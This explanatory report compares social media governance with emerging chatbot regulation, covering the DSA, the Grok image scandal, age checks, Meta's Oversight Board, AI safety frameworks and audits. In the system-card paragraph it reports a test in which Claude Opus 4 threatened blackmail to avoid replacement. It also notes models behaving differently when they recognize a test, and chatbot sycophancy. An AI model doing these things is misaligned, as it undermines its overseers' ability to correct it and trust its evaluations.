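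ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its web search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But many conversations involve no search. If someone asks for a list of hotels, ChatGPT works much like a search engine. If she then describes an argument with her husband, it replies from what it learned in training. It is unclear whether the DSA's duties cover that second exchange.

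Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment might have to cover ChatGPT's chat function, because a company must also assess "related systems" and chat could count as one. Sycophancy, emotional dependence and bad replies to people in crisis occur mainly in ordinary chat, so an assessment limited to search would examine which websites ChatGPT cites and leave out most of what worries parents. Either way, OpenAI will have to assess its advertising system and publish a record of its ads, which the first European users are starting to see.

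The AI Act regulates by technology rather than by audience. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits people's age, in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The Act has no separate category for companion chatbots, and most fall outside its list of high-risk uses, such as hiring. The EU has also postponed the duties for those high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European parent worried about a companion app would have to prove manipulation and significant harm, which is difficult for the same reasons chatbot research is.

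### Grok and the eleven months to a ban

Europe's legal response to sexualized images was much faster. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users replied to photographs of women, and some of children, by asking Grok to make edits such as putting the person in a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly.

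The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. That works out at:

3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 24 × 60) ≈ 190 images a minute

The group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so most of the pictures were not nudes. But the number shows how generative AI changes this kind of abuse. Making a convincing fake once took skill or a specialized app. With Grok, users only had to type a sentence under somebody's holiday photograph, and X then showed the result to other users.

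| Date | What happened | Time since 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's public image tools to paying users | 11 days |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act | 2 weeks |
| 14 January | X says it will block edits that put real people in revealing clothes; California's attorney general opens an investigation | 16 days |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation under the DSA | 4 weeks |
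| 27 July | An EU amendment banning such tools enters into force | 7 months |
| 2 December | The ban begins to apply | 11 months |

Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok temporarily in January, and privacy regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries of their own in February.

Regulators could investigate within weeks because Grok was part of X, which the DSA and the Online Safety Act already covered. This was partly luck, because private chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share material with each other could fall outside the British law. In February the government promised to close this gap. The law did little to limit the first wave of images. X introduced its own restrictions under threat of investigation, but only after Grok had posted most of those 3 million pictures, and the restrictions were incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok soon afterwards, it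 produced sexualized pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often told it that the person did not consent.

The new ban, part of the AI Act, covers "nudification" apps and AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU went from scandal to enforceable rule in eleven months, which is fast compared with the more than three years it took to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law. It could move quickly because the harm was obvious, hardly anyone would defend the product, and lawmakers were already amending the Act for other reasons, but none of these conditions holds for sycophancy.

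The ban also acts earlier than most social media law. It bans the tool to stop people from making abusive pictures, whereas by the time a platform removes one, the victim's classmates may already have copies. That is an advantage, but the ban works only on companies that regulators can reach. Anyone who has already downloaded an image model can run it at home, and app makers can move their websites abroad. The ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of how much difference it makes.

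### Would time limits and age checks suit chatbots?

The Australian law and the Meta settlement protect children mostly by keeping them off the service, either entirely or after a certain number of hours. Sarah Kreps doubts that time limits would suit chatbots, because teenagers also use them to learn. A limit on total minutes would treat an hour of algebra the same as an hour with a romantic character.

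She is right about a limit on total use. But a rule could count only some kinds of use, and the Meta settlement already does this by exempting messages and longer videos. Companies can also restrict the relationship a chatbot offers without restricting tutoring. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced teen accounts that bar romantic chats and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings for the user, according to Huamani and Ortutay. A pupil with such an account can still ask about the causes of the First World War at eleven at night. These restrictions need software that can distinguish a romantic conversation from a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*, and it will sometimes block the discussion or allow the romance.

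Ambrose's paper for ITIF goes further. Ambrose argues that age checks, content restrictions and bans did not work for social media, and that by copying them for AI, legislators are cutting children off from useful tools. The paper also advises against time limits set by law and against "scapegoating" sycophancy. It accepts, however, that chatbots need rules for children. It recommends better parental controls, specific measures for conversations about suicide, and a setting that lets a parent mark a phone as a child's, so that apps receive that signal without collecting identity documents.

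Australia's results support part of this argument. Four in five children still use the platforms despite the ban, so it has not protected many of them. But half of those who kept accounts had never faced an age check, which is evidence that companies failed to carry out the policy, not that checks fail when used. The dispute over sycophancy is different because the evidence, including the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, comes from chatbots themselves. It is fair to ask whether a law can define sycophancy well, but calling it a scapegoat understates that evidence.

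Child-safety advocates reply that companies have already had the benefit of the doubt. Kristin Bride, whose son died after severe bullying on Snapchat, told Huamani and Ortutay that children cannot afford "any more mea culpas". Dana Suskind, a professor of pediatrics, objects to releasing a product to a whole population and studying the harm afterwards. Common Sense Media has recommended since 2025 that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots. It makes no such recommendation for homework tools, so Kreps's point about schoolwork is not an argument against its position. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, wants privacy law and large civil penalties to remove companies' business reason for keeping children attached.

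California faced this choice in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's companion chatbot law and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The stricter bill would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. Newsom feared that no developer could rule that out, so the bill might have banned minors from chatbots altogether. The advocates' case is strongest for apps sold as a friend or lover, where a ban would interfere little with a child's schoolwork. It is weaker for ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for both companionship and schoolwork, sometimes in the same conversation.

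Any such rule needs some way to tell children from adults, and checking age intrudes on privacy more with chatbots than with feeds. A chatbot company that asks for a passport can attach a legal name to a conversation about an abortion or a debt, while a video platform learns the name of someone who watches videos. Estimating age from the conversation avoids the passport, but the company then has to analyze private chats. ITIF's device setting avoids both problems, but it only protects children whose parents know about it and use it.

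## Can the companies be left to check themselves?

For most of the social media era, governments left platforms to police themselves. Napoli and Adi count this and the lack of a dedicated regulator among the main reasons social media governance failed. They think both lessons apply directly to generative AI, where the stakes may be higher. John Wihbey of Northeastern University also wants a new US agency. He told Northeastern Global News (2025) that it might look more like a citizens' assembly or a jury than a regular commission. Its basic task would be to make companies fill out paperwork and hand over data.

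*Self-Supervision* (2023), an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, argues instead that companies should regulate themselves more seriously, since many promising bills will never become law. Its example comes from the early 1960s, when US broadcasters proposed a cap on advertisements per hour and the government forbade it as anticompetitive. A station that cut its ads alone would have lost income to its rivals, whereas a shared cap would have cost them all about the same. Similarly, a platform that makes its feed less gripping may lose viewers to one that doesn't. Self-regulation can therefore fail even when managers mean well, and competition law can block the agreement that would help.

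### What Facebook knew about teenage girls

The documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 included Facebook's own research on teenagers. One in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, according to Michigan Public (2021). KQED's *'Repeatedly Misled the Public'* reported that 13.5% of teenage girls in one study said Instagram worsened thoughts of suicide, and 17% said it worsened eating disorders.

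Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* describes what appear to be the same results, but gives them as percentages of the girls who already had the problem. If 10% of the girls in a survey had thought about suicide, for example, 13.5% of that group would be only 1.35% of all the girls surveyed.

Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of global safety, told senators that the surveys were "not causal research" and that on most issues more teenagers thought Instagram had helped than harmed them. Both points are fair, since people can be wrong about what makes them unhappy. But another Facebook executive, Neil Potts, conceded to NPR (2021) that girls with body image issues reported feeling worse. The company also wrote in its notes that the disturbing findings "should not be ignored".

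Facebook could have run better research, and it had started to. In 2020 it worked with the survey company Nielsen on an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings made public in November 2025, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result and says the method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, but outsiders could not judge it because they did not know about the experiment.

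Haugen told the Senate that Facebook needed the kind of regulation that covers tobacco, cars and opioids, according to WHYY's *Watch live* (2021). Her leak may also have made cautious executives less willing to commission internal research, because that research can now end up in front of a jury, as a Meta memo about 11-year-olds did in Los Angeles. A law that requires companies to study certain risks and publish the results would remove much of the advantage of avoiding such research.

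### The Oversight Board

Meta has accepted more outside judgment than any other platform. It announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the violence in Myanmar, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. The board's roughly 20 members decide whether individual posts stay up, and Meta has promised to follow those decisions. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which the company must answer within 60 days but can reject.

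A case from Cambodia shows the difference between these two powers. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents. Kenji Yoshino, a board member, says on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members feared Hun Sen might block Facebook in response. Meta still took the video down, but it rejected the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts.

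The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or about 8,600 appeals for each decision. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, thinks it is misguided to criticize the board for this ratio, because many appeals concern simple mistakes that Meta is happy to correct. Yoshino agrees that the board's recommendations have mattered more than its decisions. One recommendation led Meta to label AI-generated and altered media.

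The board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. The annual report's breakdown, from August 2025, supports a more modest claim:

| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
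| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The figure of about three quarters includes work in progress and work for which Meta has published no proof. Published evidence shows at least partial implementation for only 34%.

The board also depends on Meta for information. A whistleblower, not Meta, revealed cross-check, a program that gave prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts. The board then investigated and found that harmful posts had stayed up for days awaiting that review. In January 2025 Meta overhauled its moderation rules without consulting the board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

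Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. It cannot take back money it has already committed, which protects individual decisions, but it can decline to give more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had since cut the funding significantly, was referring fewer cases, and might stop paying after 2028. The following month, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board had enough money to last through 2028. Social Media Today put the additional funding at $13 million.

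European law now offers users another way to appeal, through independent bodies certified under the DSA. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in a year and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the post, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate. Platforms don't have to follow these rulings either, but they can't abolish the system.

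No other platform has created a board like Meta's. Klonick says that people at TikTok and YouTube considered creating one, but that their companies' reputations were not suffering enough to make it necessary. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis too. OpenAI has an advisory council on mental health, but its advice is non-binding, and Carozza and Nossel point out that all but one of its members are based in North America.

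### Safety work that companies cut

Companies sometimes voluntarily publish unflattering research about themselves. In 2021 a Twitter team that Belli had co-founded reported that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed most of the team within days. He also promised a diverse moderation council, but two months later dissolved the one Twitter already had. Twitter told Australia's online safety regulator that between October 2022 and May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, and the engineers among them by 80%.

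Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) describes a similar retreat at Meta, which has been dismantling moderation and leaving more of it to AI and users. The clearest example is fact-checking. Meta began paying outside organizations to assess suspicious posts in 2016, and in January 2025 it announced that it would end the US program. Zuckerberg gave censorship as a reason, but PolitiFact, one of the paid fact-checkers, replies that fact-checkers never had the power to remove posts. Meta decided what happened to a post and had exempted politicians from fact-checking.

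In the United States, Meta now relies on community notes, which appear under a post only if users who normally disagree both rate them helpful. Notes on X have reduced engagement with false posts, so the change was not necessarily harmful. It is hard to tell whether Meta's notes work as well as fact-checking did, because Meta has not released the necessary data. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) asked Meta to review and share the US results before expanding, and noted that community notes often rely on fact-checks. The Board was still waiting for Meta's criteria for deciding which countries were too risky.

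### How researchers lost access and regained some of it

Outside researchers could check some of the companies' claims as long as they had data. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that its privacy agreement with the FTC required it to stop them. An FTC official publicly rejected that explanation.

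In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics. The cheapest package for large-scale research reportedly cost $42,000 a month. In August 2024, less than three months before the US election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, admits academics and nonprofit researchers but excludes most newsrooms. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company has continued to expand access to the library.

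These companies could withdraw access because no US law obliged them to give it. In 2023 Carlton and Neikrie backed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would have opened platforms to independent researchers vetted by the government. They proposed similar access to AI models. But Napoli has also written about congressional committees and state attorneys general that discouraged research on disinformation, according to a summary from Duke University, and the same politicians could put pressure on a new US regulator.

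The DSA gave researchers two legal rights to data from the largest platforms. They can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For private data, such as the results of a platform's own experiments, they apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organization, disclose their funding, protect the data and study a systemic risk. If the regulator approves, the platform has to comply or propose another way to provide what the project needs.

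So far the law has produced more public data than private data. It created a database in which platforms record each decision to restrict a post. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analyzed all 353 million records that eight large platforms submitted in its first 100 days, and found many inconsistencies, most of them in X's records. Access to public posts has come more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain such data, and in December it fined X partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers gained a way to obtain private data only on 29 October 2025, so it is too early to expect many finished studies.

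### What AI companies promise and publish

The leading AI developers have written safety frameworks, which state what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before releasing a model that crosses it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

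A company can change a framework it wrote itself. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its framework and left it to other rules. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. As with the broadcasters' ads, each company fears being at a disadvantage if it is the only one to show restraint.

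Most developers also publish system cards, which are reports on how a model performed in tests before release. Some of the results are embarrassing. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described an invented scenario in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Facebook published nothing comparable with its 2018 feed change. AI companies have also published detailed rules for their models' behavior, and OpenAI has published an account of the sycophancy failure and an estimate of how many users are in crisis. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released tests of each other's models, which found sycophancy in models from both.

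Social media platforms disclosed some information. Since 2018, Facebook has reported how many posts it removes, and Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. AI developers say much more about tests before release than about what happens afterwards. They usually do not disclose how heavily user approval counts in training or how a new version affects how often users return.

This disclosure has been largely voluntary. In March 2025, Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card. Independent evaluators have had to accept conditions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

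### Do the new laws rest on self-assessment?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act have made parts of this mandatory. Belli argues that both laws rely mainly on companies' own assessments, because the company runs the tests, chooses the method, defines the harmful behavior and doesn't need anyone else to confirm the result.

California's SB 53 leaves most of the checking to the companies. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must state whether outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. A stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits. But SB 53 does make a company's promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk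 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines as dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who found that a chatbot was harming hundreds of teenagers in separate conversations would probably not be protected by this law, although other whistleblower laws might apply.

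Belli's description fits the AI Act less well. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess their own risks first, but the code of practice that most leading developers have signed also requires independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The code also covers harmful manipulation, which is closer to the harms that worry parents than the risks SB 53 covers. Meta refused to sign the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models itself, appoint experts to do so and fine developers. How much this adds to self-assessment depends on how often the Commission uses these powers, which it has had for four months.

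### Looking inside a private conversation

Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions, so in one respect chatbots are easier to audit than feeds. Cheng and colleagues could send the same quarrels to 11 models, while nobody outside Facebook can run its feed on a thousand invented users. What outsiders lack is knowledge of what real users ask, and they need that to work out how often things go wrong:

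overall failure rate = sum of (share of conversations of each type × failure rate for that type)

Suppose tests show that a chatbot fails in 2% of very long conversations and 0.1% of short ones. The overall failure rate is 0.29% if one conversation in ten is very long, but about 0.10% if one in a thousand is. The tests are identical in both cases, and only the company knows which rate is right. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested.

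Donated conversations supply some of the missing information, as in the Rutgers study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations. Users can download their own chats, so donations would be harder for a company to block than the New York University extension was for Facebook. But studying rare problems requires enormous samples. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a study of 10,000 donors would include about seven of them, and fewer if people in crisis are less willing to share their chats. Donors also reveal secrets about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

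Legal protection would help researchers who test chatbots. Many companies' terms forbid getting around safeguards, so someone who checks whether a chatbot will give a child dangerous advice risks losing their account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. This would make testing safer, but it wouldn't give researchers any information about ordinary users.

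Companies can publish statistics about ordinary users without showing anyone's chats. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in December 2024, has a language model summarize each conversation without identifying details. Other software then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users and gives analysts only the totals. OpenAI's usage studies also rely on software to sort messages. These methods protect privacy fairly well, but the company still chooses the categories and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can't check whether the software confuses jokes with crises.

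A mandatory audit could fix that. Belli compares it to food safety, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take their own samples. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can measure the bacteria in a sample of chicken, while experts may disagree about whether a chatbot was kind or sycophantic to a grieving widow. But an auditor could start with narrower questions, such as how often the chatbot gave suicide methods to people who had mentioned wanting to die.

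Meta's settlement with the states already provides for an independent auditor, and the DSA will require one for ChatGPT from 2027, though perhaps only for its search function. An auditor will learn little from a few thousand conversations chosen by OpenAI. It would learn more by running its own software on a random sample inside OpenAI's systems. If it could also have clinicians review some conversations with the names removed, it could measure the error rates that are missing from OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis.

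## Would regulating earlier have been wiser?

Facebook had passed a billion users more than a decade before the EU began requiring audits of the largest platforms in 2023. Many people conclude that governments should regulate AI sooner. In 2023 Carlton and Neikrie warned of "a narrow window" before generative AI became too entangled with society, the economy and politics for anyone to hold it to account. But legislators who act that early have to write rules for effects nobody has seen yet. Kristin Bride, the campaigner whose son died after being bullied on Snapchat, asked Huamani and Ortutay, "How are we going to get at what we don't know is coming?"

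### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

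A technology becomes harder to change partly because other technologies and institutions adjust to it. Publishers rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's feed, for instance, and small shops came to depend on its ads. Change also becomes politically harder, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, because people who benefit from a technology band together and resist controls.

Some invented numbers show when it pays to act early. Suppose a change to a product costs 1 unit now and 10 units later, and there is a 20% chance that it will prove necessary. Acting now costs 1 unit for certain. Waiting costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, plus a share of any harm done in the meantime. If the later change would cost only 3 units, waiting costs 0.6 plus that harm, so it may be the better choice. In general, early action is cheaper if:

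cost now < chance that the change is needed × (cost later + harm done meanwhile)

Asking whether earlier regulation would have been wiser assumes that the early rule would be the right one, and that waiting would eventually reveal whether the harm was real. The second assumption has not held up well for social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on social media's causal effects as still inconclusive, two decades after Facebook's launch.

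Collingridge thought control was possible. His advice included choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and managing how far society comes to depend on any one of them. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma but neglect the remedies he proposed.

By that standard, chatbots are a mixed case. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the old model, so OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. ChatGPT's ads went from nothing to $1 billion in annualized revenue in under seven months. The case for acting quickly is therefore stronger for advertising and companionship, where people would already resist a change, than for the wording of answers.

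### How quickly the companies responded

Companies can add protections without waiting for a law, and OpenAI has done so sooner than Instagram. Instagram did not ask new users for their date of birth until December 2019 (The Canberra Times, *Instagram to start checking users' age*). In 2021 it stopped adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them and began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, according to Instagram's *Asking People for Their Birthdays*. Meta then introduced teen accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see (Meta, 2024).

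OpenAI started with parental controls (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version with stricter defaults, including break reminders and a study mode that guides pupils through homework instead of giving them the answer.

| Step | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2010 | November 2022 |
| First settings named above for teenagers or their parents | March 2021, after 10 years and 5 months | September 2025, after 2 years and 10 months |
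| Teen accounts | September 2024, after almost 14 years | August 2026, after 3 years and 8 months |

OpenAI introduced teen accounts for ChatGPT in roughly a quarter of the time Instagram took, but the gap is much smaller when measured in users instead of years. Instagram passed a billion monthly users about six years before it introduced teen accounts, while ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users at almost the same time as it got them. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT when OpenAI introduced the first parental controls.

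OpenAI could also learn from Instagram's example. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that scrutiny of social media may have pushed AI companies to move faster. Each company acted under pressure after a teenager's death. MIT Technology Review's *Instagram has started asking new users for their birthdate* reports that Instagram had been adding safety tools partly because of anger over the suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose account contained distressing material. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced the controls shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued.

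OpenAI could easily have found some of the problems before launch by running a test that researchers ran in 2025. According to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), the researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behavior but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or extreme dieting.

### What a legislator in 2010 could have known

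In 2010 Facebook had about 500 million users, and Instagram was a new app for sharing filtered photographs, shown in chronological order. Some of the later harms were already foreseeable.

| Later harm | What people knew by 2010 | A rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz app collected data on its users' friends | Canada's privacy commissioner had warned in 2009 that app developers could reach friends' data | No access to a person's data without that person's consent |
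| Strangers contacted children | A long-standing worry. In 2008 MySpace had agreed with US attorneys general to make profiles private for 16- and 17-year-olds | Private accounts for minors by default |
| Facebook's ranking rewarded angry comments | Facebook already ranked posts, but it introduced these weights in 2018 | Access for researchers to the company's data and experiments |
| The army spread hatred in Myanmar | Almost nobody there was online. Warnings reached Facebook from 2013 | Enough reviewers who read the language of each large market |

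So a legislator could have written precise rules against the first two harms. The second rule was already partly industry practice, yet Instagram did not adopt a similar default until 2021, 13 years after MySpace's agreement. The other two harms needed broader rules, which would have helped people notice them and respond sooner even though nobody could predict them.

Legislators acting earlier might well have chosen worse rules. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill requiring schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to block social networks, mainly out of fear of sexual predators. The Senate never passed it. The bill would not have addressed ranking or data collection, and pupils without a computer at home would have lost the most.

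An early law can still fail because of how it is written. Since 2000, US law has required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. A site for a general audience has this duty only if it actually knows that a user is that young, which gives it a reason not to ask. Until December 2019, most new Instagram users only had to tick a box to say they were over 13.

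Broad laws already in force can work faster. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with an age question and clearer privacy information. The regulator was enforcing a 2016 privacy law that was broad enough to cover chatbots, though it wasn't written with them in mind.

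### The case for waiting

Early rules can prevent useful services from appearing. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that light US regulation, including Section 230, helped the largest internet companies develop in the United States instead of Europe or Asia. American investors and a huge home market also helped, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. The impact of Europe's privacy law is easier to estimate because the law took effect on a single day in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps probably depended on data that people never meant to share. But legislators can easily overlook the benefits of apps that nobody builds.

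Rules can also protect the companies that legislators most want to restrain. If a law cost every company $5 million a year, Meta would spend 0.0025% of its 2025 revenue on it, while a rival with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012, could hardly have afforded a large compliance department. Legislators can exempt small companies from their strictest duties, as the DSA does. That solves most of this problem, but a small company such as Character.AI can attract vulnerable users too.

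Rules about speech may spread beyond their original purpose. Writing in Techdirt, Molly Buckley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says US lawmakers first presented age checks as a narrow measure against pornography and now want to bar young people from social media entirely. Britain has made the same shift in about a year. Buckley also argues that estimating age from behavior, which avoids identity documents, gives platforms another excuse to keep collecting data on users' behavior. This is a good reason to limit what an age check may store, but it applies less to rules that need no age check, such as a ban on manipulative chatbot replies to users who say goodbye.

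The broadest argument for waiting is that adults have feared nearly every new medium. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives the example of Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking, but many parents today would be glad to see their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

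Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages:

1. Adults grow alarmed about a new technology and link it to some wider change, such as rising violence or depression.
2. Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause but leave scientists to find the answer.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, since they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Before they have useful results, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

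Comic books show how regulating early can produce bad rules. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictions on their content, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Chatbot legislation, which Ambrose describes as the latest case of a "legislative reflex" to protect children, could go wrong in the same way.

But the next fear may be justified even if earlier ones were exaggerated. Orben argues that people stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because research had shown radio to be harmless. And unlike a radio play, a chatbot answers a child personally and can remember what the child said. Past exaggerated fears are a good reason to demand evidence about chatbots themselves, but they cannot replace that evidence.

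Like Collingridge, Orben argues that complete evidence will come too late to be useful. She wants governments to make provisional decisions without waiting for it, monitor the results and correct the decisions if needed.

### Testing on the population

Dana Suskind, the pediatrics professor who objects to studying harm only after a product's release, told Huamani and Ortutay that with social media "we had it all backwards". Medicine shows the alternative, because a drug company must test a new drug before selling it. How much could such a test reveal about a chatbot? If nobody in a trial of *n* people comes to harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000, they would need:

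3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 people

That is a large trial, but only 0.0025% of ChatGPT's current weekly users. In practice it would need to be even larger and include a comparison group, because some people become suicidal or delusional without using a chatbot. It would also need to last long enough for attachment to develop. No trial could reveal harms that appear only once nearly everyone uses a product, such as the trap that keeps students on TikTok.

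Testing before release would catch obvious failures and miss many rare or slow ones. A company could find more of the rare and slow ones by releasing a product in stages, to thousands of people and then to millions, and checking for harm at each stage. What the company checks matters as much as how many people use the product, as OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update on a small group showed.

In 2025 Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University proposed a way to act before the evidence is complete. As the University of Cambridge summarizes their argument, companies leave safety research to independent scientists who lack money and data. The scientists cannot produce causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Orben and Matias suggest public registries of harm, similar to those for car crashes, and "minimum viable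 evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. They would lower the standard further if a company withholds its data or obstructs research.

This would change companies' incentives, because a company that hid an unwelcome experiment would face action sooner. A lower standard also means more mistaken rules, so it makes most sense for measures that a government can easily reverse. Changing a default setting for a year is easy to undo, but a national system of identity checks could gain supporters who would oppose removing it.

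### Is social media too mild a comparison?

All of this assumes that society can still correct a harm after discovering it. People who expect humans to lose control of AI, or criminals to use it to kill on a huge scale, think social media is a misleading model because those harms could not be undone. No court could recall a virus the way it could order Meta to change Instagram. In the formula above, the harm done in the meantime becomes so large that even a small chance of it can justify acting early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that when harms cascade from one system to another, an early response based on limited information might prevent them, while a later, better-informed one might no longer work.

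These people prefer comparisons with nuclear and biological technology. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. The nuclear comparison has a practical weakness, because inspectors can count uranium, while anyone can copy a finished AI model in minutes. The comparison fits the training of the largest models better, since that takes scarce chips and enormous data centers.

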